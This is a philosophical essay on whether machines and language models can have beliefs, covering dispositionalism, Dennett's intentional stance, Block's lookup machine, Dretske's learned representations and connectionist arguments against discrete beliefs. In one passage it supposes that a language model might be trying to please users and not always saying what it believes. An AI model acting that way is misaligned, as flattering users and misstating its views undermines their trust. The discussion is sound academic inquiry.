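In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that a machine that did everything a believer does but felt nothing would be at best an in-between case of belief. People want to know what their friends believe partly because they care what those friends privately think and feel. If someone said that plaid dungarees were hideous and refused to wear them, but felt a secret thrill on seeing a pair, most people would hesitate to say that she believed they were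 hideous.

On this view, brains and inner mechanisms matter only because they produce the dispositions. An alien with a completely different inner structure could recoil from the dungarees, avoid buying them and think less of anyone who wore them. Schwitzgebel expects most people to agree that this alien believes the dungarees are hideous.

He doubts that scientists will soon agree on whether any machine is conscious. He therefore introduces "belief*", which leaves out conscious experience and requires only the behavioural dispositions and those cognitive dispositions that can be described in terms of behaviour. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it reliably says so when asked, relies on it when relevant to something else, rarely denies it or says it doesn't know, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and continues to do all this unless it gets new evidence.

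In March 2025, Schwitzgebel found that the language models of the day often failed these conditions. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. That model is now long out of date. Even then, Schwitzgebel thought models did well enough on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, to have beliefs* about it.

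Suppose a nursing robot keeps a patient's pills in a certain drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time it rolls to the old drawer, finds nothing and starts to search. The natural explanation is that it thought the pills were there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will talk this way because it is useful, and will drop the asterisk, so that "belief" comes to mean what "belief*" means now. If he is right that belief in the present sense involves experience, this change in the word's meaning would give people a new concept without showing that robots had beliefs in the old sense.

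### Models of a mind

Juliet, a professor in one of Schwitzgebel's examples, sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent, but reacts to her students in ways that suggest otherwise. For Schwitzgebel she is another in-between case. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, think the question of what she "really" believes may be badly posed. A real person like Juliet might just feel more comfortable with white students. Her conduct would still be unjust, but it would come from a preference, which a question about her beliefs would miss.

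They conclude that the unconscious mind is a disorderly mass of dispositions that isn't divided into beliefs and desires. On their view, a belief ascription is a model in the scientific sense, a deliberate simplification that picks out part of this mass. In *Lack of Attitude*, a chapter in the same collection as Schwitzgebel's, Crane and Farkas (2026) apply this to standing beliefs in general. They argue that such ascriptions are useful but don't correspond to robust, enduring states.

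This view implies that finding out what you believe and making up your mind are sometimes the same. A meat-eater with doubts about farming may reflect on all her reactions and conclude that she does believe animals matter enough for her to change her diet. Crane and Farkas think there need not be a fact about whether she discovered this belief or created it.

Their proposal suits Ramsey's chicken well. One can model its behaviour as a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous and a desire to stay healthy, or simply as a dislike of those caterpillars. If a creature does nothing but avoid them, there may be no fact that favours either model. The drawback is that we then learn little from "the chicken believes they are poisonous" beyond what the chicken eats.

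### Dennett's intentional stance and the chess program

An observer can predict what something will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will do what is reasonable given them. Daniel Dennett called the third method taking the intentional stance. He argued that a system has beliefs if the stance reliably predicts what it will do, and that there is no deeper test. Philosophers disagree about how much reasonableness the observer should assume.

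Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three criteria for a good explanation of this kind: its predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails the second criterion, since we have no independent way to tell when apples want this. Saying that a friend bought coffee because she wanted some does well on all three. Atomic physics would in principle predict the friend's behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

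Dennett's best-known example is a chess program that, according to a rival designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing that queen around the board, but no part of the program represented anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett later called beliefs "real patterns". A pattern is real, in this sense, if it lets someone describe or predict events more efficiently than by listing every detail, and the program's early queen moves were such a pattern.

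Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, points out that several quite different programs would fit the designer's remark:

- The program considers its weaker pieces first and moves the queen only if nothing else scores well. But its scoring rewards aggression, which is rare in the opening, so it turns to the queen too soon.
- The program fights for the centre of the board with poor tactics, and good opponents exploit them to draw the queen out. The goal of an early queen is then the opponent's.
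- The program contains the instruction to bring the queen out early, and simply carries it out.

Cummins denies that the program believes anything about its queen in any of these cases. Even in the last case, the program follows the instruction much as a rubber band follows the rule "if pulled, stretch". On this view, a belief has to be usable as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence.

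Dispositionalists can accept much of this without looking inside the program, because the three versions would behave differently in other circumstances. Against a weak opponent, the second might not bring its queen out early. A player who really believed in bringing the queen out early would do so against anyone, might advise others to do the same, and might give up the idea after enough defeats. The designer had therefore found a real pattern, but it was only a small part of the pattern people expect of a believer.

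### Block's machine

If the whole pattern is enough for belief, it shouldn't matter what produces it. Block tried to show that it does matter. His target was the claim that a machine is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, if it can respond sensibly to anything that people type to it. He imagined a machine that works as follows:

1. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour, and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
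2. A person types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The person types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

The machine would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves are really theirs. Block accepts that Martians with minds built differently from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that some inner processes are too poor for intelligence, whatever behaviour they produce.

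One reply is that the machine couldn't exist. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that a definition of intelligence has to hold for possible machines, not only real ones. His answer works against a definition, but it doesn't show that sensible conversation is poor evidence of thought in the actual world, where no machine could store so many replies.

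Some critics would add that an intelligent system must work without such an enormous store. Block replies that they are then conceding his point that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

Another reply is that the machine would run out of stored conversation and fall silent in the second hour. Block notes that programmers could provide for two hours, or ninety years, and that people can't talk forever either. He concedes that people with unlimited memory might be able to go on indefinitely, but thinks a behaviourist can't say so without referring to mental mechanisms. But any particular machine has a limit on how long it can converse, which a longer-lived person could exceed, and we can observe that without a theory of mechanisms.

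*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, also attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the machine is unintelligent at all. If a program could model a human mind, another program could automatically compute all its replies in advance and store them in a table. McDermott thinks that the table would be an optimized version of the first program, with the same intelligence and a shorter life. This conclusion is hard to accept, since looking up a product in a multiplication table is not multiplying. But the example weakens Block's appeal to the programmers, because nobody would have thought of the puns in this table before the program generated them.

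Defenders of the behavioural view have to decide whether Block's machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel can say that if the machine has no experiences, it is not a full believer. But a robot version, which Block also describes, would still have beliefs* about almost everything, at least for as long as its store lasted. Dennett's followers can't easily deny that it has beliefs either. An explanation that mentions the table would be accurate, but only someone who could search 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations could use it to make predictions, whereas "she thinks it will rain" would predict well.

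The hillside machine also matches the beginning of a sequence and supplies the rest. But its sequences came from its own sensors, so Block can't dismiss its recall of rain as the product of a programmer's thought. He would have to rely on his other reason, that the process is too simple.

### Language models as libraries

Some people say about language models roughly what Block said about his machine. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares them to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have thought without thinking anything themselves. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into a view they call bibliotechnism, according to which language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and their words have meaning only because people's words do.

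A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is about Shakespeare because the original is. Language models also write sentences nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think the library view can explain why these are meaningful too. A program that randomly swaps names in sentences might print "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because the program took its words and grammatical form from sentences people wrote. A language model's sentences can inherit their meaning from the text it learned from in a similar but more complicated way.

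Invented names are harder to explain on this view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure and describe that person's life under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited that reference from the training text.

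A defender of the library view might say that the people involved give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would refer to Robespierre even if the request had come from a program typing words at random, with no user intending anything. They think the most promising alternative is that readers give the name its reference. But suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from the croak, but it wouldn't be a word for rain.

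If a system has beliefs whenever beliefs explain its behaviour well, a simple solution is that the model intended the name for Robespierre. This solution depends on that theory of belief. The objection also depends on the judgement that the name refers to Robespierre before anyone reads it, which a defender of the library view could reject. Lederman and Mahowald admit they haven't ruled out an account based on readers. Still, the example shows a difference from Block's machine, where any new name would have come from a programmer.

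### The hillside machine with one action and with many

Suppose the hillside machine again has a hatch, this time over some tools, and closes it whenever it recalls rain. Over a hundred days like those in its memory, it would close the hatch on the 40 that were dark and windy, and it would rain on 30 of those. Closing the hatch is useful if and only if it rains, so by Ramsey's formula the machine believes on each of those 40 days that it will rain, and it is right on 30 of them.

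On Schwitzgebel's account, a single disposition is far from enough for belief. Dennett's criteria also give no reason to attribute a belief to the system, because the description "it closes the hatch when the morning is dark and the noon windy" is just as simple as one that mentions belief, and it is never wrong.

The comparison changes if the machine learns three more signs of rain, such as a falling barometer, and controls six things, including the hatch, a sprinkler and a drying rack. Listing its responses to each sign would then take 4 × 6 = 24 rules. An observer who said that each sign leads it to expect rain, and that it does six things when it expects rain, would need only 4 + 6 = 10. The shorter description also predicts more, because if the machine learns a fifth sign, the observer can expect all six actions to follow it from the start. The machine's behaviour therefore has a real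 pattern in Dennett's sense.

The drying rack also makes up for the missing "not". With only a hatch, the machine does the same thing on a light, calm day, when it recalls sun, as on a light, windy day, when it recalls nothing. If it puts out the rack only when it recalls sun, it behaves differently when it has evidence of a dry afternoon than when it has no evidence either way.

Having many actions can also count against belief. Suppose that each of the six devices consults the memory separately, and that the memory draws its answer at random in proportion to its counts. On a dark, windy day, the chance that all six get the same answer is

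(3/4)⁶ + (1/4)⁶ ≈ 0.18.

On the other 82 per cent of such days, the machine would do some things that suit rain and others that suit sun, perhaps closing the hatch and putting out the washing. Nobody could have seen this by watching only the hatch. But if the memory always gives the most common answer, the devices agree.

Even then, the machine still lacks parts of the pattern, because it can't take account of what its actions are for or of news that a sprinkler caused its rain readings. In Schwitzgebel's terms, it would be an in-between case even of belief*, since it prepares for rain much as a believer would but doesn't respond to evidence like one.

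## The view that belief needs representation but not symbols

Fred Dretske borrowed from Ramsey the idea that beliefs are maps by which we steer. On Dretske's view, a believer's inner representations need not be symbols, but they must guide its movements because of what they represent. Something inside the hillside machine makes it close its hatch on dark, windy days. Whether the machine believes anything depends, for Dretske, on what that something is and how it came to control the hatch.

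### How learning turns a sign into a representation

Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains Dretske's account with the example of a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a bar delivers food only while a light is on:

1. Some state of the rat's brain, C, occurs only when the light is on. C therefore indicates that the light is on, as smoke indicates fire.
2. At first C has no connection with pressing the bar. The rat sometimes presses it anyway, and gets food if the light happens to be on.
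3. The food strengthens a link from C to pressing. This happens because C indicates the light, since a state unrelated to the light would not have predicted when pressing paid off.
4. C thereby acquires the function of indicating that the light is on. The metal strip in a thermostat has a similar function, but the strip got its function from a designer and C got its function from learning.
5. A state whose function is to indicate something represents that thing. Because C also guides what the rat does, it is a belief, or at least a primitive version of one.

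The fourth step makes error possible. Smoke without fire fails to indicate fire rather than indicating it falsely. But something can have a function and fail to perform it, as a diseased heart does. If a camera flash sets off C after the training, C represents the light as being on when it isn't.

Dretske also wanted to explain how the content of a belief could affect behaviour. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes Dretske's distinction between two kinds of cause. The triggering cause of a particular press is the occurrence of C. The structuring cause explains why C leads to pressing rather than something else. In the rat's case, it is the fact that C indicated the light during training.

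Learning matters because it allows an individual's behaviour to change according to what its internal states indicate. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points partly downwards, so bacteria that swim towards it reach deeper water, away from the oxygen that is toxic to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske denied that these bacteria have full beliefs because they lack associative learning and an integrated set of representational systems. Natural selection explains why these bacteria have magnets, but an individual bacterium would swim north even if doing so killed it. By contrast, a rat that has learned to respond to a light in one way would have learned to do something else if the light had come to signal a shock.

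Mandelbaum treats association as a rival to belief, whereas Dretske treats it as one way of producing beliefs. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because Dretske identifies the belief with the state that learning has put to use, not with the associative link. He also thought that how many such states a believer needs was largely a question about how to use the word "belief".

### What a learned state represents

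The hillside machine's designer connected its hatch, so by Dretske's standard any function its recall of rain has is borrowed from the designer, like the thermostat's. Suppose instead that the machine at first closes the hatch at random. A moisture sensor strengthens the link from the machine's current state to closing whenever closing keeps the tools dry, and weakens it whenever the machine closes the hatch needlessly. After some months, recalling rain makes the machine close the hatch. Learning has recruited the state because of what it indicated, but it isn't clear what the state indicated.

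In Dretske's early work, a state N indicates F only if

P(F | N) = 1,

that is, only if F is certain given N. The machine recalls rain on exactly the 40 dark and windy days in its hundred. Given the recall, the probability that the day is dark and windy is 1, while the probability of rain is 30/40, or 0.75. So on this definition the state represents a dark, windy day, and the machine makes no mistake on the 10 days that stay dry.

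Dretske later accepted weaker correlations. The recall raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.75, so it can now count as indicating rain. But it also indicates wind, low air pressure, and that closing the hatch will keep the tools dry. Buckner presents this as a dilemma, because weak indication allows error but leaves too many candidates for a state's content, while strict indication gives the state a definite content but leaves too little room for the mistakes real learners make even during training. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thinks the failure points towards a better theory.

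The rat raises the same difficulty. In Stich's version of the box, the switch that turns on the light also closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food. C then indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, and that pressing the bar will bring food. Stich can't see how to decide which of these C has the function of indicating.

His butterfly example shows why this matters for error. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and birds learn to avoid them. Viceroys look like monarchs. The bird's state indicates monarchs if the region has no viceroys, but only that the insect is one or the other if viceroys are common. Where viceroys are rare, Stich thinks there is no principled way to decide which of these the state indicates. A bird there that avoids a viceroy may have mistaken it for a monarch or correctly classified it as a monarch or viceroy.

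One solution is to look at what the state is used for. *Teleosemantics*, by the philosopher David Papineau, gives the example of monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. On this theory, the first call is true when there is a leopard, the second when there is an eagle and the third when there is a snake, because those are the circumstances in which the responses would help the monkeys survive. By the same reasoning, the hatch-closing state is about rain, because rain makes closing the hatch worthwhile, and it is false on the 10 dry days. The theory shares a weakness with Ramsey's account of the chicken. Closing the hatch would be just as useful against hail, so the state may mean only that something harmful to the tools is about to fall.

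### Maps

A collection of unrelated states would make a strange set of beliefs, even if each state had a definite content. One state could have the function of indicating wind and another of indicating wind and rain, with nothing in common between them. Most defenders of representation expect more structure, partly because thought is systematic. Philosophers including Elisabeth Camp, Michael Rescorla, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson have argued that this structure can be at least partly like that of a map.

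A map with a barn drawn above a mill represents the barn as north of the mill, and swapping the two drawings represents the mill as north of the barn. The hillside machine's stored journeys couldn't do this. A map can also show the barn in the wrong place. It therefore meets the requirement of representing something as being some way, which Mandelbaum thinks associations fail, and it does so without containing a sentence.

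Maps are easy to update. Moving one landmark on a map of ten can change its distances to the other nine at once, whereas someone who stored each distance as a sentence would have to find and rewrite nine sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this in favour of maps, because when people change one belief, many others seem to change with it, without any effort.

It is harder for a map to be vague than for a sentence. The sentence "there are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves open the number, shape and location of the lakes, but anyone who draws them on a map has to put them somewhere. Similarly, a weather chart can easily show rain over the hill, but it can't easily show only that it will rain somewhere in the county.

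Maps also have trouble representing negation. If a map shows no barn by the river, there may be no barn, or the mapmaker may never have looked. A user who assumes the map is complete can treat every blank as an absence, but then can't use a blank to record ignorance. Drawing a barn and crossing it out would solve the problem, but the cross would work much like the word "not". The hillside memory's failure to recall rain is ambiguous in the same way.

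One ordinary map cannot place a barn both north and south of a mill, whereas a store of sentences can hold a contradiction as easily as anything else. People have inconsistent beliefs, so a mind that used maps would need several of them and some way of relating them.

Maps are better evidence that belief doesn't require sentences than that it doesn't require symbols. A drawing of a barn that can go anywhere on a map is arguably a symbol in the strict sense, because it is a discrete item that recombines with others. The philosophers Blumson and Johnson have questioned whether maps and languages differ in any important way. A relief map that shows altitude with continuous shading is less like a language, because it has no separate pieces to rearrange.

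### Possibilities left open and ruled out

On Stalnaker's account, to believe something is to rule out possibilities, which doesn't require any particular format. A believer believes whatever is true in all the situations it has not ruled out. On the hillside, a creature that has ruled out everything but a dark, windy and rainy day believes the 128 propositions, out of 256, that are true on such a day. One of them is that it will rain unless the air is calm, which the machine's active items could not specify. Another is that the air is not calm, which the creature believes without an item that stands for "not".

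Something has to determine which possibilities a state leaves open. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) quotes Stalnaker's 1984 definition, on which a creature believes that P if it is inclined to do things that would generally get it what it wants, provided that P and the rest of its beliefs were true. This makes Stalnaker partly an ally of the dispositionalists. But a creature's closing the hatch can be explained equally well by its expecting rain and wanting the tools dry, or by its expecting sun and wanting them in the shade. Stalnaker therefore also used a causal condition. Roughly, a state is the belief that P if, when everything is working properly, the creature is in that state only because P is true. This condition resembles Dretske's idea of indication.

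The drawback of Stalnaker's account is that it treats beliefs that are true in exactly the same situations as one belief, which causes problems even outside pure mathematics. Suppose a gardener believes that there are 91 paving slabs in a pile. In every possible situation in which there are 91 slabs, there are enough for exactly 7 rows of 13, so on this account the gardener already believes that too. Yet the gardener may try several layouts and be surprised when this one works. The card-sorting experiment described earlier raises the same difficulty, since its two descriptions apply to the same cards in every possible pack.

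Stalnaker answered some of these cases by saying that a person can have several separate belief states and fail to combine them. The gardener might have one state that guides counting and another that guides laying slabs. This also allows for inconsistent beliefs, much as having several maps does. It helps less with the cards, where people seem to have all the information they need and differ only in how they represent it. This problem may matter little for a rat, because we rarely have evidence that a rat distinguishes between two descriptions that are true in all the same possible situations.

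### Two machines built without stored formulas

Engineers have built something close to Stalnaker's picture. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed a theory of "situated automata", machines whose states count as knowledge because of how they are related to their surroundings. Their definition was that

a machine in state s knows that p if p is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in state s.

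The "possible" situations are those that fit the designer's assumptions about the machine and its environment. Suppose a wire in a robot carries a current only when there is a wall ahead. While the current flows, the robot knows that there is a wall ahead, although nothing in it resembles the sentence "there is a wall ahead". Designers could still use logical formulas to describe what they wanted a robot to know and do. A program then turned the formulas into a circuit. The finished robot contained no formulas to search through, so it could react within a fixed time.

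By this definition, the hillside machine knows on a dark, windy day that it is dark and windy, but it doesn't know that it will rain, because some of those days stay dry. The definition also shares Stalnaker's problem, since the machine knows every consequence of what it knows. Very many things also count as knowing something. If only running water makes pebbles round, for example, a round pebble counts as knowing that it has been in running water. Dretske would exclude the pebble because its shape has no function. More importantly for our question, whatever a machine knows in this sense is true, so the theory explains how a state can carry information without symbols but not how it can be a false belief.

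In *A neural dynamic network drives an intentional agent that autonomously learns beliefs*, Tekülve and Schöner (2020) designed a simulated robot that can get things wrong. It moves along a line past buckets of paint and coloured canvases, and can pick up paint and apply it. The researchers give it a desire to see a canvas of a certain colour. Colours in its world mix by arbitrary rules, so the robot has to learn from experience what colour each paint produces on each canvas.

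The network has nodes for eight colours in each of three roles: the paint, the canvas and the result. What Tekülve and Schöner call a belief is a further node, linked to one colour in each role. It works as follows:

1. When a canvas changes colour, and no existing belief node fits what happened, the network selects an unused node and links it to the three colours involved. One experience is enough.
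2. When the robot wants a yellow canvas, the node for a yellow result excites the belief nodes linked to it and inhibits the rest. One of them wins, and activates the paint and canvas colours that the robot should look for.
3. If the canvas turns a different colour from the one the active belief node predicted, a mismatch detector inhibits that node, and an unused node learns the new combination.

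In one run, the robot had already learned that purple paint turns a purple canvas yellow, and then learned from one trial that it does the same to a blue canvas. In another, the researchers changed the world so that a combination produced cyan instead of the expected blue. The robot dropped its prediction and learned the new rule.

In *Autonomously learning beliefs is facilitated by a neural dynamic network*, an earlier description of the model, Schöner and Tekülve distinguish beliefs from memories because beliefs combine concepts, such as blue, instead of particular experiences. The roles also give the robot's states more structure than the hillside machine's. "Purple paint on a blue canvas" and "blue paint on a purple canvas" differ in which colour is the paint and which is the canvas, not just in which came first. Still, a belief node is only linked to its colours and doesn't contain them,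 and purple as a paint has a different node from purple as a canvas. Fodor and Pylyshyn would call these labelled nodes, not symbols.

Oddly, the robot never erases a rejected belief, so the node for the combination that now gives cyan still has its link to blue. If the robot wanted a blue canvas again and knew no other way to get one, it would select this node and repeat its mistake. Tekülve and Schöner suggest giving rejected beliefs less weight in a later version. They also acknowledge that the scenario is minimal, and that the robot would need concepts of relations, such as "near" or "larger than", to form more powerful beliefs.

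### When the "rain" state is false

The painting robot shows how the difference in direction of fit between belief and desire could appear in a machine. Suppose it wants a blue canvas, expects a certain paint to produce one, and gets cyan. Although its desire and expectation concern the same colour, the mismatch shuts down only the expectation. The desire stays active and keeps the robot working until it sees a blue canvas. This gives us a reason to call the expectation false and the desire merely unfulfilled.

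Nothing comparable happens in the hillside machine when it recalls rain and the sun comes out. If its designer meant the recall as a forecast, the recall is false, but only because of the designer's purpose, as with a stuck thermometer's reading. If the machine has learned to use its hatch, the recall is false on Papineau's theory even without a designer, because it led to an action that only rain would have justified.

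Buckner thinks that richer contents require the system to detect its own errors. On his theory, the system learns from failed predictions, and a state represents whatever this learning is likely to make it a better indicator of. Suppose an animal takes a plastic decoy for a duck and so expects quacking. When it hears none, it may come to rely more on sounds and less on shape. Such corrections tend to make its state a better indicator of ducks, so the state was already about ducks when the decoy fooled the animal. Similarly, when Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty", he thinks she could be wrong about the tiger because she was learning to tell cats from tigers. A frog that never learns to stop snapping at metal pellets has a state without this richer content, so the state cannot be wrong in this way.

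It is surprisingly hard to say whether the hillside machine passes this test. When a 41st dark, windy day stays dry, the share of such days with rain falls from 30/40 to 30/41. We can write this change as

new share = old share + (outcome − old share) / 41,

with the outcome counted as 0. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1/41, so the machine revises its share exactly as an animal would that learned from its errors at that rate. But the machine is still only counting days, and no part of it registers an error.

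If only the revisions matter, the machine qualifies as well as the animal does. The difference would show if detecting an error led to a search for better signs of rain. A machine that began to use a barometer after several false alarms would be adjusting its state to track rain rather than dark skies and wind. That would be a good reason to say that the state had been about rain all along and was false on the dry days.

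### Whether language models meet these conditions

To assess whether language models represent the world, Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the main theories of representation and argue that the models meet all of them.

| Condition | Some of the evidence they cite |
|---|---|
| Inner states carry information about the world | A separate program read the state of an Othello board from the activity of a model that had seen only lists of moves, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent |
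| These states affect what the system does | Altering that activity changed the moves the model predicted |
| The system reasons with them in familiar ways | GPT-4 resembled people in how it used an object's purpose, structure and use to judge whether it was a mop |
| Their structure mirrors what they represent | GPT-3 could identify south and west after seeing only examples of north and east |
| A process of selection produced them | Training keeps the settings that reduce errors in prediction |

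The last condition is the closest to Dretske's. Critics object that training rewards a model only for predicting text, so its states have no function of representing anything else. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict text, in which case training would select for it. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't remove Stich's difficulty. A state that indicates a black piece on a certain square also indicates which moves are likely to come next in the list, and training alone doesn't settle which of these the state has the function of indicating.

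Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge counterevidence. Some models that learned that A is B failed to infer that B is A, and the Othello model may rely partly on thousands of narrow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein also think that representation can come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of the conditions.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about belief, which on most theories requires stable dispositions to act as well as representations. Language models that write software can plan, test their code and try again when something fails, and it is natural to describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. But small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does. They consider two explanations for this that would still allow models to have beliefs. Each conversation might produce a different agent with its own beliefs,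 or one stable agent might be trying to please different users and not always saying what it believes. They regard it as an open question whether language models have beliefs.

They also discuss an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a state is a belief only if the believer can change it in response to strong evidence. A language model's connection weights usually stay fixed once training ends, so whatever they store would fail this test. But the model's momentary activity does respond to new information within a conversation. A model could therefore have occurrent beliefs without standing ones.

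## Whether each belief must be a separate part of the system

If a language model has standing beliefs, its connection weights encode them, and each weight helps produce answers on many unrelated subjects. No part of the model seems to be its belief that Paris is the capital of France. That should worry anyone who thinks beliefs are stored sentences, but not a dispositionalist. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argues that people ordinarily take beliefs to be separate states. It concludes that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, nobody has beliefs.

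### The argument from spread-out storage

In one example, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues think most people would find this story perfectly intelligible. They accept that beliefs depend on one another, since nobody could believe that the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars and keys. But once Henry has that background knowledge, he can gain or lose the belief on its own.

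Their other examples concern which beliefs influence a person on a given occasion. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying. People assume there is a fact about which belief led him to infer this, or whether both did.

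Ramsey and colleagues call this conception of belief "propositional modularity". To show what a system without it would be like, they built a small network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They encoded each of sixteen short sentences as sixteen 0s and 1s, and trained the network to output above 0.9 for the ten true ones, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for the six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". The network also classified some new sentences correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

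The network has 73 adjustable numbers, one for each of the 64 connections from input to hidden units and the 4 from hidden units to the output, plus 5 biases (fixed amounts added to a unit's total). The code for "Dogs have fur" switches on 8 input units, so the answer depends on 8 × 4 + 4 + 5 = 41 of these numbers. "Cats have fur" also uses 41, including 33 of the same ones, and no group of numbers is used for only one sentence.

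Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of model, where each proposition has its own node, a programmer could add the new one and leave everything else alone. The painting robot described earlier learns in this way. But the two trained networks differed all over, and none of the differences corresponded to the added sentence. (This comparison is weaker than it looks. Two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would usually differ all over too, if they started from different random weights.)

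Their argument runs as follows:

1. People ordinarily take beliefs to be separate states with contents, each of which can be active on one occasion and inactive on another.
2. A network like this one has no such states.
3. If human memory is a network of this kind, nothing in it is enough like a belief to count as one.
4. So if human memory is a network of this kind, people have no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues don't say whether human memory is such a network. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs could use the argument to reject the network theory instead. The argument applies only to networks that spread information widely, have hidden units with no clear meaning of their own, and are meant as theories of thought rather than of the hardware that carries it out.

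The third step is harder to defend than it may seem, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, but Copernicus didn't show that there are none. Chemists, however, did conclude that there is no caloric, the fluid once supposed to explain heat. Ramsey and colleagues think we would similarly conclude that there are no beliefs, but admit that this is a judgment call. The philosopher William Lycan would give up large parts of the ordinary conception of belief and still say that there are beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues reply that by such a generous standard phlogiston exists too and is really oxygen.

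### Separateness at a higher level of description

Separate items in a system can be hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden code like this in their network would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to their critics to find one.

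Some critics proposed that the beliefs are patterns of activity in the hidden units. "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), and other sentences produce other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues answer that a pattern lasts only while the network is processing its sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they see no way to say that one such disposition helped produce a given answer while another played no part, which is how Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train are supposed to differ.

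Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, had already offered a different way to reconcile networks with symbols. He thought the exact laws of much of thinking apply to the activity of individual units, but large groups of units can behave approximately like symbols. He compared the two levels to quantum and Newtonian physics. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but it explains the motion of everyday objects, and quantum physics explains why it works so well. Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary published with the paper, argued that mental symbols would be more like caloric, the heat fluid that turned out not to exist, because nothing in a network resembles them closely enough.

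One of the conditions Smolensky gives for the approximation is that stored patterns hardly overlap. We can see why size matters here. Suppose each of n units takes the value +1 or −1 at random, and we measure the overlap of two patterns on a scale where identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones 0. The typical size of the overlap between two random patterns is

1 / √n.

The overlap between two random patterns of activity, measured by cosine similarity, is typically about 0.5 in size in a network with 4 units and 0.01 in one with 10,000. A large network can therefore keep many patterns nearly separate even though every unit takes part in all of them. Four hidden units leave little room for this, so we can conclude little about large networks from the failure to find separate beliefs in such a small one.

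The philosopher Andy Clark argued that networks with different weights can have something in common at a higher level, which researchers can find by grouping the patterns of activity that different inputs produce. In NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, the patterns for vowels and consonants fell into separate groups. Networks trained from different starting weights sorted their inputs in similar ways. This answers well the complaint that networks storing the same information have nothing in common. It helps less with Clouseau, because we can't tell from a grouping of momentary patterns which of his standing beliefs had an effect.

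### Whether people ever assumed separate parts

If people can truly say what Dennett's chess program thinks about its queen, they are not making a claim about the program's parts. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* likewise defends a reading of commonsense psychology that would not be threatened by the discovery of networks with no separate part for each belief. On this kind of view, the 1990 argument refutes a theory about what beliefs are but does not show that there are no beliefs.

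A dispositionalist can explain Henry's lapse easily. Before his nap he would have gone to the refrigerator for his keys, and now he would search his jacket. The rest of his dispositions are nearly the same. This doesn't imply anything about how his brain stored the information.

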